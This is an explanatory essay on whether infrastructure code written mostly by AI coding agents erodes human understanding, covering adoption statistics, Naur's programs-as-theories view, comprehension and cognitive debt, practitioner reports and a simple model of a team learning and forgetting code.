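# Loss of human understanding in infrastructure code written mostly by AI

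## Infrastructure software and how much of it AI writes

Infrastructure software is software that many other systems or public services depend on. It includes the programs that clear payments between banks, the crew-scheduling systems of airlines, the storage and networking layers of cloud providers, and thousands of free libraries that websites load. An infrastructure codebase is the source code of such software. People constantly need to change it because security holes turn up, hardware wears out, and laws change. They have to do this without breaking the running system, and until recently the person making the change nearly always understood at least part of that system.

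Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much of the writing of infrastructure software. People used to learn about this software in the process of changing it, and the worry is that fewer people will now understand the code. An ordinary fault that engineers today fix within hours could then become a large failure that nobody can promptly repair.

### The path of a change

In a hypothetical case, a developer at a bank maintains the program that sends payment orders to a clearing network, the system through which banks settle what they owe one another. The network sometimes fails to respond and a payment hangs, so she decides that the program should wait five seconds and resend the order.

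That is perhaps ten lines of code, but to write them she has to find out whether the customer will pay twice if the bank sends the same order twice. She reads the surrounding code and learns that the network recognises duplicates by an identification number, and that the bank's program generates a new number each time it sends an order. Her retry therefore has to reuse the original number. She makes the change in her own copy of the codebase and records it as a commit, a saved set of edits with a short message. She might explain in the message why the retry reuses the number, but more likely she won't write it down.

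Next she opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague or maintainer reviews before it enters the codebase. (A maintainer has the authority to accept changes into a project and is responsible for keeping it working.) The colleague reviewing hers asks what would happen if the network were down for an hour and forty thousand payments all retried every five seconds. She makes the pauses between retries grow longer with each attempt. Meanwhile, a server runs the project's tests, small programs that feed the code known inputs and check the outputs, and they pass. The colleague approves the change, she merges it into the shared codebase, and a few days later it goes out in a release, the version that handles customers' money.

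Seven months later, one of the program's dependencies changes. Dependencies are pieces of software that a program needs in order to work, and this one is a free library for network connections that strangers maintain. Its new version starts retrying failed requests on its own. Nobody at the bank notices, because nothing fails. Together, the two sets of retries create a latent defect, a fault in running software that does no harm until certain conditions are met. One Monday the clearing network slows down, every stalled payment turns into a dozen messages instead of four, and the extra load slows the network further. The bank now has an incident, an unplanned disruption that people must deal with at once. The engineer on call goes back to the previous release, which is the usual remedy, but it doesn't help because the new library came in three releases ago. She calls the colleague who reviewed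 the retry. He remembers his question about the forty thousand payments, and within half an hour they find the two sets of retries and switch one off.

The bank's staff learned about the system as a side effect of their work. The developer learned about duplicate orders because she had to write the code, her colleague learned about retries because he had to approve it, and the engineer on call learned how the library behaves because payments were failing. Besides the ten lines of code and the repair it wanted, the bank got several people who could handle the next fault in that part of the system.

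### What coding agents do

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs tools to finish a programming task with little human input. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe it as a simple loop around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to search the codebase, open or edit a file, or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. A user can approve every step or let the agent run unattended, and some agents also write the commit and open the pull request.

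Older AI assistants only offered to complete a line or a block while the developer typed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) distinguishes agents from these assistants because agents work without continuous guidance, work across many files, break a task into steps, and deliver mainly pull requests. The developer at the bank could now type one sentence about hanging payments and get back a finished proposal with tests. She might study it or only glance at it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) repeats a description of this shift as a move from "human-authored, agent-assisted" code to "agent-authored, human-reviewed" code.

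An agent starts without any knowledge that a team has never written down. Many projects therefore keep plain-text notes on their structure, commands and conventions, which the harness gives to the model at the start of each session. Robbes and colleagues call these notes guidance files. Agents sometimes write them themselves. Such a file may now contain a rule about reusing identification numbers that one developer would once have had to remember.

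Agents have begun to review and repair code too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes several cases from its own engineering in *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and the company's retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic chose these cases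 and sells the product in them, so they show what agents can do at their best rather than on average. They do show that an agent can now do the work at each of the points where someone at the bank learned something.

People remain involved mostly as reviewers, and they have trouble keeping up. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same on a far larger scale, in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. The study compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times to separate the tools' effect from other trends. When firms used agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Reviewers at these firms were still reading proposed changes closely enough to object to them.

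### How much code AI writes

No single figure exists for how much infrastructure software AI writes, partly because people count different things. Some count lines of code, while others count commits or pull requests, and a person may have written most of the code that AI "assisted".

Anthropic explains its count better than most companies. As of May 2026, it attributes more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The company regards the lower figure as conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that other programs generate. Higher numbers in the press tend to describe individuals. For example, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes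 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) describes the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", but does not specify whether the share is measured in lines, characters or changes. It also does not separate code written by agents from completions in the editor. Early in 2026, the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave investors a figure for agents alone, saying they wrote about half of the company's code, The Stack reported.

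For other large companies, the public numbers are older or less precise. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* collects several. Snap said that AI generates at least 65% of its new code. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. Meta's numbers are targets from internal documents, not measurements. The target for some teams in the first half of 2026 was for 65% of their engineers to use AI for more than three quarters of the code they commit. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers more broadly. They estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The survey relies on developers' estimates of their own AI use, and "assisted" can include many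 kinds of help.

GitHub hosts much of the world's software development and can count activity there directly. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports figures that GitHub published with its yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026). In September 2026 agents drafted 110 million pull requests, over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. The number of agent-drafted pull requests rose about sixfold while their share rose less than threefold, so the total must have at least roughly doubled in half a year. Merged pull requests also rose, from 43.2 million a month in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) to about 108 million a month in the following report year, when they totalled 1.3 billion. The share of pull requests that agents draft may differ from the share of code that AI writes, because people may rewrite an agent's draft, and a pull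 request that a person opened may contain a lot of AI-written code.

Outsiders who count the traces that AI agents leave in public repositories, where projects keep their code and its history, mostly find lower shares. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) is a running tracker of pull requests, while *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counts commits. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers software it classes as critical, but its definition is broad enough to include a million repositories.

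| Source | Unit | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, from GitHub | Pull requests that began as an agent's draft | over 40% | September 2026 |
| Amplifying | Sampled public pull requests that carry an agent's mark | 32.5% | to 27 September 2026 |
| AI World | Pull requests with an agent as co-author, critical open-source software | 10% (2% in October 2025) | May 2026 |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits that bear an AI attribution, as a share of non-bot activity in the tracked projects | 6.7% (1.6% in December 2025) | March 2026 |
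| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of a coding agent | 22.20–28.66% | February 2026 |

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from their dates, since every series that runs over time rises steeply. The estimates also use different units. A project counts as an adopter if it has a single trace of an agent, however little the agent did there. A share of commits, on the other hand, probably understates the share of lines, because Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than commits people made alone. All the outside counts miss agents whose users have turned off the traces, which takes one line in a settings file.

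Old, widely used software matters more for infrastructure than new software, but most AI-written code may be in new software. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found that a large proportion of the newly created projects in its sample were built almost entirely by agents. Robbes and colleagues found some bias towards young projects, but large, mature projects had adopted agents at similar rates to small, immature ones. Using the same adoption data, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Microsoft, Google and Apache are the organisations with the most projects that use agents. A great many companies run the Apache foundation's server and data software.

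None of these figures covers an electricity grid, an air traffic control system or a card-payment network. They come from technology companies' self-reports, a survey of developers, and a code-hosting platform. Grid operators and airlines typically keep their control software in private repositories that outsiders cannot survey. According to EconoTimes, even the share across the software industry is unmeasured. The extent of AI-written code in public infrastructure is therefore close to unknown. It could be large even where an operator forbids its staff to use agents, because AI-written code can also come in through the operator's cloud provider and open-source dependencies.

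### The worry in six premises

One Anthropic employee, whose remark appears in *When AI builds itself*, mentions days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". The worry about infrastructure is that many people will have such days at once, with systems that others cannot do without. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Safe repair and change need someone who understands the system. At the bank, going back to the previous release failed, and what worked was a person who knew about the retries.
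2. People understand AI-written code less well than code they write. They skip the finding-out that writing forces on them, and reading a finished proposal does not replace it.
3. AI-written code is no easier to maintain than human-written code, and perhaps harder. So the code itself does not compensate for a weaker grasp of it.
4. Understanding is already held by few, and AI thins it further. A widely used library may rest on one or two maintainers, and the newcomers who would have learned by writing and reviewing now do less of both.
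5. Failures spread through shared software. When thousands of services use the same library or the same cloud, a fault there reaches all of them.
6. Nothing else makes up for missing human understanding. Coding agents, tests and mathematical proofs of correctness may all help, but none of them can take the place of a person who knows the system.

Therefore, large failures that cannot be promptly repaired become more likely.

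A person can accept premise 1 without accepting premise 6, though the two are similar. Premise 1 is about how engineers have repaired systems up to now, while premise 6 is about substitutes for a knowledgeable human. Someone who expects agents to find and fix faults unaided will reject premise 6 but grant that repair has required such a human in the past. Premises 2 and 3 also depend on each other. If AI-written code were far simpler to work on, people wouldn't need to know it as well, and the gap between what they understand and what their work requires, which some authors call comprehension debt, might never arise.

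The argument needs premise 5 to conclude that the failures would be large. Without it, the loss of understanding would lead to many local breakdowns that are hard to fix. These would be costly and miserable for the people affected, but everyone else's systems would keep running. The conclusion is comparative and gives no number or date for the risk. Each premise is also a matter of degree, so if one holds only for some code or some teams, the conclusion is correspondingly weaker.

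## What it means to understand a program

Premise 1 is that safe repair and change need someone who understands the system. Whether this is true depends on what "understands" means. The premise is false if understanding a system means knowing every line, because engineers routinely repair systems that none of them knows in full. Defining it as knowing whatever the repair turned out to require makes the premise trivially true. Programmers and researchers have looked for a workable definition between these two since at least the 1980s.

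### Programs as theories

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, made the most influential attempt to explain what it means to understand a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this knowledge a theory and regarded the program text and its documentation as secondary.

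Peter Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Even planning where to put the furniture can involve a theory. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics must not only know its general laws but also see that they apply to pendulums and planets, and recognise similar cases.

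A programmer who has the theory of a program can therefore explain how it maps onto the world, naming the activity that any part of the text handles. She can justify why each part is the way it is. When somebody wants the program to do something new, she can also see which existing facility the request resembles and build on that. The developer at the bank knew that an identification number stands for one payment. If the bank later let customers split a payment into four equal instalments, she would see at once that the instalments look like duplicates but aren't, and that each needs its own number.

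Naur's best-known evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run. Group A had built a good one. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to build on group A's. Its contract gave it the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Group B sent group A its proposals for adding the new features. In several major cases, the proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documents described at length, and instead added patches to the compiler's structure that "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Group A's members spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. About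 ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

The documents contained the relevant facts, but group B did not see that they applied to its problem. However, this is a single case, which Naur describes without names or measurements, and group B may have read too little of the material it had.

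His other case is closer to premise 1, because it concerns diagnosis and repair. A producer sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, yet they regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

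Naur also explained why the compiler decayed. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the correct behaviour. Some of these extend the design and others are patches that don't fit it, but only a person who has the theory can tell them apart. A change can therefore work and pass its tests but still make the program harder to change later.

Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. Newcomers keep a program alive by working closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's guidance. Naur called it "strictly impossible" for a new team to revive a program by rebuilding its theory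 from the documents alone.

That claim is stronger than Naur's own discussion supports. He goes on to warn that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with the code in places. This implies that a new team can build some theory of an abandoned program, even if it can't recover the one the original programmers had. A different theory may be enough for a repair, as long as it is right about how the program behaves. Naur preferred to discard the old code and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more, but an airline whose crew-scheduling system has just failed can't do that.

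### Enough understanding for the task

Research on program comprehension, which studies how people work out what code does and why, allows for degrees of understanding, whereas Naur's theory sounds like something a programmer either has or lacks. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, found that researchers had hardly ever defined what they were measuring, and proposed defining comprehension as a person's intentional effort and "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". The meaning covers what the code does, what it should do and what its author intended. To judge the degree, a researcher compares the developer's mental model of the program with the program itself, in light of what the developer is trying to do.

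Engineers therefore do not always need a complete mental model. An engineer who only has to restart the payments program needs to know whether a restart will lose the orders in progress. One who adds a currency needs to know how the program rounds amounts and can probably ignore the retries.

Developers have to decide what to read before they know what matters. Wyrich recounts a 1980s experiment in which Littman and colleagues asked programmers to modify a program. Some systematically traced how data moved between its parts, while others read only what seemed relevant to the task. The selective readers could end up with a weak mental model, meaning they knew what the parts did but not how they interacted when the program ran. The systematic readers modified the program more successfully. This supports premise 1 fairly directly, although the programmers chose how to read, so the systematic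 readers may also have been better programmers.

Developers spend most of their working day understanding code, according to two field studies that Wyrich reviews. In one, which examined 740 sessions by 18 developers, understanding took about 70% of their time and editing took 5%. In the other, which followed 78 professionals at two Chinese companies, understanding took about 58%. It is much harder to establish how well developers understand the code. The few studies that compare common measures of comprehension mostly find that these measures do not correlate, so a group that does badly on one test might do well on another.

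### Knowledge held across a team

On a large system, no single developer can know enough for every task. *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems* (Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, 1988) used interviews with staff on 17 large projects to trace how three problems hurt productivity and quality: changing requirements, poor communication, and what it called the thin spread of application domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the activity the software serves rather than of programming. *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development* (Kraut and Streeter, 1991) gives the example of a cockpit display, which requires a team to know about aircraft as well as computers, though usually too few of its members do.

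The knowledge was thin and unevenly spread. Johnson writes in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a wiki page that quotes the 1988 study, that the systems were mostly military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more. On many projects, one or two people, typically senior engineers, took prime responsibility for the design. On about a third of the projects, one such person had remarkable control over the outcome, and colleagues sometimes credited that person with saving the system. These designers stood out because they knew the application domain better than their colleagues did. One person quoted in the study said somebody had to spend "a hundred million dollars to get that knowledge in my head".

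Curtis and colleagues studied design, so their interviews do not show who could have repaired these systems once they were running. But the missing knowledge was the kind Naur thought essential, knowledge of how a program relates to the world, and a project with hundreds of staff could depend on one or two people for it.

The others could still do good work if they knew whom to ask. Shared understanding is the knowledge of a system that a team holds between its members, including who knows what. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* that a gap in one person's understanding need not matter as long as the team can get the knowledge when the work requires it. At the bank, the engineer on call didn't know about the first set of retries, but she knew whom to call.

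Some evidence suggests that this kind of knowledge makes a practical difference. In *Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams*, Faraj and Sproull (2000) argued that having experts on a team is not enough, because members also have to know where the expertise is, recognise where the work needs it and apply it. Across 69 software teams, the ones that did this better also performed better. The comparison was cross-sectional, so it can't rule out that good performance made coordination easier. Kraut and Streeter surveyed 563 people on 65 projects at one company and found that they got much of their information directly from other people. The respondents thought their projects relied too much on formal tracking procedures and too little on personal contact beyond the immediate workgroup. *Managing Design Knowledge to Provide Assistance to Large-Scale Software Development* (1992) used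 "folklore" to mean undocumented knowledge that others can get only from human experts.

A team can also lose its shared understanding even when no one leaves. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team on an entrepreneurship course that had been adding features quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. They hadn't written the reasons down either.

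### Hard cases

Some developers can describe what a program does without knowing why it was written that way. Imagine a new hire at the bank who knows that the retry copies the old identification number but not why. He could trace a crash in that part of the code. But if a colleague suggested generating a new number each time, to match the rest of the program, he would have no reason to object, and the change would make some customers pay twice. In Wyrich's terms, he has inferred what the code does but missed what its author intended. He understands the code well enough for many tasks, but he can't tell which ones.

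Tavantzis and colleagues note that developers have always reused libraries they did not fully understand. For everyday use, they only need to know what a library does when they call it. A company can therefore use a library safely for years without anyone there ever reading its code, which looks like a counterexample to premise 1. This works as long as the library keeps behaving as its users expect and somebody elsewhere understands it well enough to fix it. The bank ran into trouble when a new version stopped behaving as expected and began to retry requests on its own. For fixes, users rely on maintainers they may never have met, and premise 4 is about how few of those maintainers there may be.

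Old banking systems are harder to classify. Suppose the programmers who wrote one have all retired without training anybody. Naur would call the program dead, but the present staff may have spent fifteen years patching it and dealing with its month-end failures. They have built a theory of it by now, and they may know better than the original programmers did how it behaves on a busy day. They can run the system and repair its familiar faults, but they might not know why the interest calculation treats one old type of account differently. If a new tax law affects that type of account, they will have to reconstruct the reason, perhaps from decades-old regulations. They may manage that in a few weeks, but in an outage they would have only hours.

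Finally, suppose that everyone who built a system has left, and the newcomers have a written account of every decision. Naur thought that no such account could contain the theory. To use a theory, a person must recognise that a new situation resembles an old one, and he held that nobody can write rules for recognising such resemblances, just as nobody can write rules for recognising a face or a tune. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because writing can teach a judgement without stating it as a rule. People learn to recognise a face from photographs, and physics students learn to spot a Newtonian problem partly from worked examples in a textbook.

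Others also reject this part of Naur's view. Barn and Clark argue that one program may have several theories and that people must be able to state those theories independently of the program. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which introduces a programming language for use with coding agents, argues that well-written natural language is a highly effective way to convey a program's theory.

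The newcomers could probably come to understand their system from the documents, but they don't understand it yet. Group B's experience with the compiler suggests that people can have a good explanation and still not see where it applies. Perfect documents would shorten the time the newcomers need to learn the system, but they would be much less help to someone who first opens them while the system is down.

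### Whether anyone ever understood the whole

The main objection to premise 1 is that nobody has ever understood a whole large system. Kraut and Streeter wrote in 1991 that many software systems were far beyond the ability of any individual or small group to understand in detail. The software in one AT&T telephone switch had about 10 million lines, and they estimated that a single million might take 500 staff-years. Engineers cope through abstraction, which lets them use a component without knowing how it works. Hochstein explains in *The Demon of the Gaps* (2026) that they divide a system into components that interact over well-defined interfaces, so no individual has to understand all of it. If that has worked for decades, AI-written code may be just one more component that most people never look inside.

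Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, takes up the same question in an earlier post that Tanglao (2026) quotes at length. He agrees that it is dangerous to build on mechanisms one does not understand, but also agrees with those who reply that this has already happened. Many developers have mental models of processors and operating systems that are wrong in fundamental ways, and no single person could understand how the telephone system works. He concludes that AI will worsen a situation "we've been in for a long time".

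The objection defeats any version of premise 1 that requires one person to understand everything, but few defenders of the premise hold that version. Storey says that no individual needs to understand all of a system, and that a team needs enough shared understanding to change it safely. Tavantzis and colleagues likewise see the risk in understanding that is insufficient for the work at hand, which they call cognitive debt. Colyer (2020), in *STELLA*, limits how finely a team can divide its knowledge, because each piece that people have to understand as a whole must fit in a single mind, even though the whole system need not.

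Abstraction also supports the objection less than it seems to, because it lets one person not know something by relying on somebody else who does. A web developer doesn't need to understand processors because the people who design them do. If an agent writes a component and nobody studies it, its users know as much as they did before, but there may be nobody who can explain the component when it goes wrong. Some faults also arise from interactions between components. Kraut and Streeter cite a then-recent disruption of AT&T's long-distance network that arose from interactions among modules after an update. Similarly, each of the bank's two sets of retries was reasonable on its own. To find a fault like that, people who know different pieces have to combine their knowledge.

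People's ability to predict what a change will do before they make it is a better test of "sufficient" understanding than a successful repair. If a successful repair were the only sign of such understanding, the premise could still be empty. Storey treats it as a reliable warning sign when a team member makes a change and the result is entirely different from what they expected. Teams can check for this during ordinary work, long before an outage.

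The premise needs one more restriction, because many repairs take little understanding. Engineers can often fix a problem by restarting a program, replacing a broken machine or going back to the previous release. Understanding becomes necessary when those remedies fail, as they did at the bank, or when the system has to do something new. It also has to be available in time, since a theory that takes a month to rebuild is no use during an outage. Premise 6 covers whether an AI system could supply it. With these limits, premise 1 becomes a claim about teams. When the standard remedies fail or the system has to change, safe work depends on people who together know the affected parts well enough to predict what a change will do, and who can combine that knowledge in the time they have.

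## Comprehension debt and how it differs from other debts

Comprehension debt is the gap between how well a person or team understands a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work on it. Its size depends on the work as well as on what people know, so it can grow suddenly when a team has to do something new.

Calling the gap a debt implies that somebody saved time by not learning the code and that somebody will have to deal with the consequences later. Many authors call it "cognitive debt" instead. Both terms have had several meanings, and the debt metaphor is more than thirty years old.

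### From Cunningham's loan to cognitive debt

Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. His team released early versions of a program for managing short-term investments and rewrote parts as they learned more. A little debt was useful because it got the software out sooner, provided the team soon repaid it with a rewrite. Without the rewrites, he warned, the program would become "unmasterable", programmers would specialise in small parts of it, and work could come to a standstill.

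In a 2009 video transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham explained technical debt as the disagreement between a program and what the team had since learned about its subject. He rejected the meaning many programmers had later given the term, which was badly written code, and said he was never in favour of writing code poorly. He wanted code to reflect the programmers' current understanding, even if it was partial, so that they could later see what they had been thinking and rework the code.

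With comprehension debt, the code does more than the team understands, whereas Cunningham's team understood more than its code reflected. Code that an agent wrote from a one-sentence request may not reflect anything the developer was thinking, so it also fails Cunningham's condition for taking on debt safely.

By 2025, bloggers were using "comprehension debt" in this newer sense. In November, jduncan (2025) quoted Jason Gorman's definition that the debt occurs "when teams produce code faster than they can understand it". Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, popularized "cognitive debt" in a February 2026 blog post. She wrote that technical debt is in the code while cognitive debt is in developers' minds, so a team can have plenty of cognitive debt even when its code is clearly written. Her later paper added a third kind, intent debt, for goals and reasons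 that nobody has recorded.

Storey has also broadened her definition of cognitive debt. The paper defined it as the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time. By November, *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) defined it as the "absence or erosion" of that understanding. Adding "absence" matters for code written by agents because the definition now covers code that nobody ever understood.

In *Comprehension Debt*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) defined the debt as the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. This definition is easy to grasp but too broad, because every library a company installed would add to its debt. Tavantzis and colleagues avoided the problem in October 2026 by measuring a team's understanding against its current or future work, and the definition at the start of this section follows theirs. In *The Comprehension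 Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) narrowed the definition further to one person's understanding for one task, which an experiment can measure.

Oertel and colleagues also list uses of "cognitive debt" that have little to do with any particular program. Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term in a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with ChatGPT. Choudhuri and colleagues used it for a cycle in which students delegate work to AI, become less able to do it alone and so delegate more. Evidence of either effect would not show that a team no longer understands its software.

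### Five problems in one program

Comprehension debt often occurs together with four other problems, but the bank's retry code could have any one of the five without the rest.

Suppose the developer writes the retry herself in a hurry and pastes the same ten lines into six places. She and her colleagues know exactly how it works, and she explains her reasons in the commit message. But to change the length of the pause, they have to edit all six copies. The bank has technical debt, meaning shortcomings in the code itself that make it harder to change later.

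If the code is tidy and three colleagues know why the retry reuses the old ID, but none of them has written down the reason, the bank has intent debt. This does little harm while the three are still there to ask.

Some practitioners call it verification debt when reviewers approve changes without reading them. For example, a developer may understand her change and document it well, but her colleague approves it without opening it. The team still has someone who can explain the code, but no second person has checked it.

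A person can also lose programming skill without losing their understanding of a program. A developer who has let agents write all her code for two years may no longer be able to write retry logic unaided. If she has studied the payments program closely throughout, she can still predict what a change to it will do. Her lost skill would be a problem for her at any employer, but the bank still has someone who understands its program.

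Comprehension debt can occur without the other debts. Suppose an agent writes clean retry code with a good note explaining the reasons for it, and two skilled programmers read every line before approving it. A year later, one has left and the other has forgotten the code. Their new colleagues are just as skilled but haven't opened the file or the note, so nobody on the team can say what will happen if the clearing network slows down. This could also happen with code written by a person.

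In practice, these problems make one another worse. Storey argues that newcomers cannot accurately understand a system whose purpose nobody has recorded, that people who do not understand a system make poor changes to it, and that those changes make it harder to understand. Distinguishing the problems is still useful, because fixing one can leave another in place. The student team she taught blamed messy code, though its members could not explain their own design. An agent could have tidied the code, but the students still would not have been able to explain the design.

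### What practitioners report

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed what people who build software write about the loss of understanding. They looked for blog posts, company articles and similar sources from early 2025 to September 2026. To find them, they searched Google and the platforms where programmers publish, followed references in sources they had already found, and used an AI model. They found 135 candidates, and 92 passed a relevance check. They scored each of these out of ten on criteria such as whether its author was identifiable and whether it gave evidence, and kept the 76 that scored at least five. Practitioners wrote 58 of the 76, and companies or vendors wrote 11.

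These sources mostly describe a problem that stays hidden while the code works and surfaces when somebody has to change or explain it. They attribute it to developers who accept an agent's output without thinking it through, tools that produce code faster than people can read it, shallower reviews and pressure to deliver. Some report that engineers avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, or that a small group ends up handling everything difficult. In one account, a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Another points out that when a senior engineer leaves, some of her knowledge survives in notes, commit messages and chats, whereas the knowledge in an agent's session disappears when the session ends.

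The review cannot show how common any of this is. Its search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so it was unlikely to find teams that have no trouble understanding their agents' code. People who blog about AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually sceptical. Many were also responding to Storey's post, so the 76 sources are not all independent, even though the reviewers left out those that merely restated her position. Tavantzis and colleagues also chose not to count how many sources mentioned each theme.

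*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and found that 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards. A developer needs only one such experience to agree, so the figure does not measure how much of their code they cannot explain.

Most of these accounts concern a gap in understanding that people fail to notice, but *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes people who noticed it and went ahead anyway. The study draws on interviews with 20 practitioners at 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, nearly all of whom also use such agents in their daily work, and a later survey of 80 more. One interviewee said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to ten or twenty thousand, and that people had started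 to give up reading them. Another described running the code and moving on if it worked, only to find later that there was no way to begin restructuring it. A third said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but felt they had no choice but to keep going.

Lyu and colleagues use "comprehension debt" only for understanding that a team knowingly puts off. They found in interviews that some teams do this because of deadlines, not because they think understanding has become unnecessary. But the 20 interviewees build agents for a living, and 15 of them work at large technology companies, so they may tolerate unread code more readily than the people who maintain a bank's payments program.

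### A model of learning and forgetting

A simple model shows how a team could fall behind. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a team absorbs 5,000 changed lines a week, by writing them or reading them closely, and forgets 2% of what it knows each week. If it understands *U* lines this week, next week it understands

0.98 × *U* + 5,000.

A team that absorbs 5,000 lines of code a week and forgets 2% of what it knows each week can understand at most 5,000/0.02 = 250,000 lines. At that point, it forgets 5,000 lines a week, as many as it absorbs.

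Suppose the team starts with a codebase of 250,000 lines that it fully understands. If the codebase grows by 15,000 lines a week, the middle of the range that Lyu and colleagues' interviewee gave, it has 1,030,000 lines after a year, and the team still understands 250,000 of them, or about 24%. If it grows by only 5,000 lines a week, the share is about 49%. The table adds two variations.

| Lines added a week | Lines absorbed a week | Forgotten a week | Codebase after a year | Share understood |
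|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 510,000 | 49% |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 1,030,000 | 24% |
| 15,000 | 2,500 | 2% | 1,030,000 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 510,000 | 10% |

The first row supports the objection that the problem is old. This team absorbs as many lines as it adds, but it forgets old lines as fast as it learns new ones, so after a year it understands less than half of its code. After three years it too would understand only 24%. Tripling the pace causes the same decline in a third of the time, which fits Storey's view that cognitive debt is not new but can now build up much faster.

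The objection leaves out that companies used to cope by employing more people. Forty such teams, each responsible for a different part, could understand the ten million lines in the AT&T telephone switch. A company that wanted to write code faster generally had to hire more programmers, and each of them learned some of the code by writing it. With agents, the code can grow three times as fast while the team stays the same size. If premise 2 is right and people learn less from an agent's code than from writing their own, the team might even absorb less than before. In the third row of the table, halving the rate of absorption cuts the share to 16%.

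A forgetting rate of 2% is probably too low for code that people touch only once. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers to rate how well they still knew a file they had worked on. The study estimated that developers who had edited their file on only one day lose half their familiarity with it in about 45 days, or roughly 10% a week. At that rate the team could remember only 50,000 lines, as in the last row. Developers who had edited a file repeatedly remembered it better, so a team that keeps returning to the same code should forget more slowly. The estimate also relies on self-ratings and describes individuals, whereas a team can remember what one of its members has forgotten.

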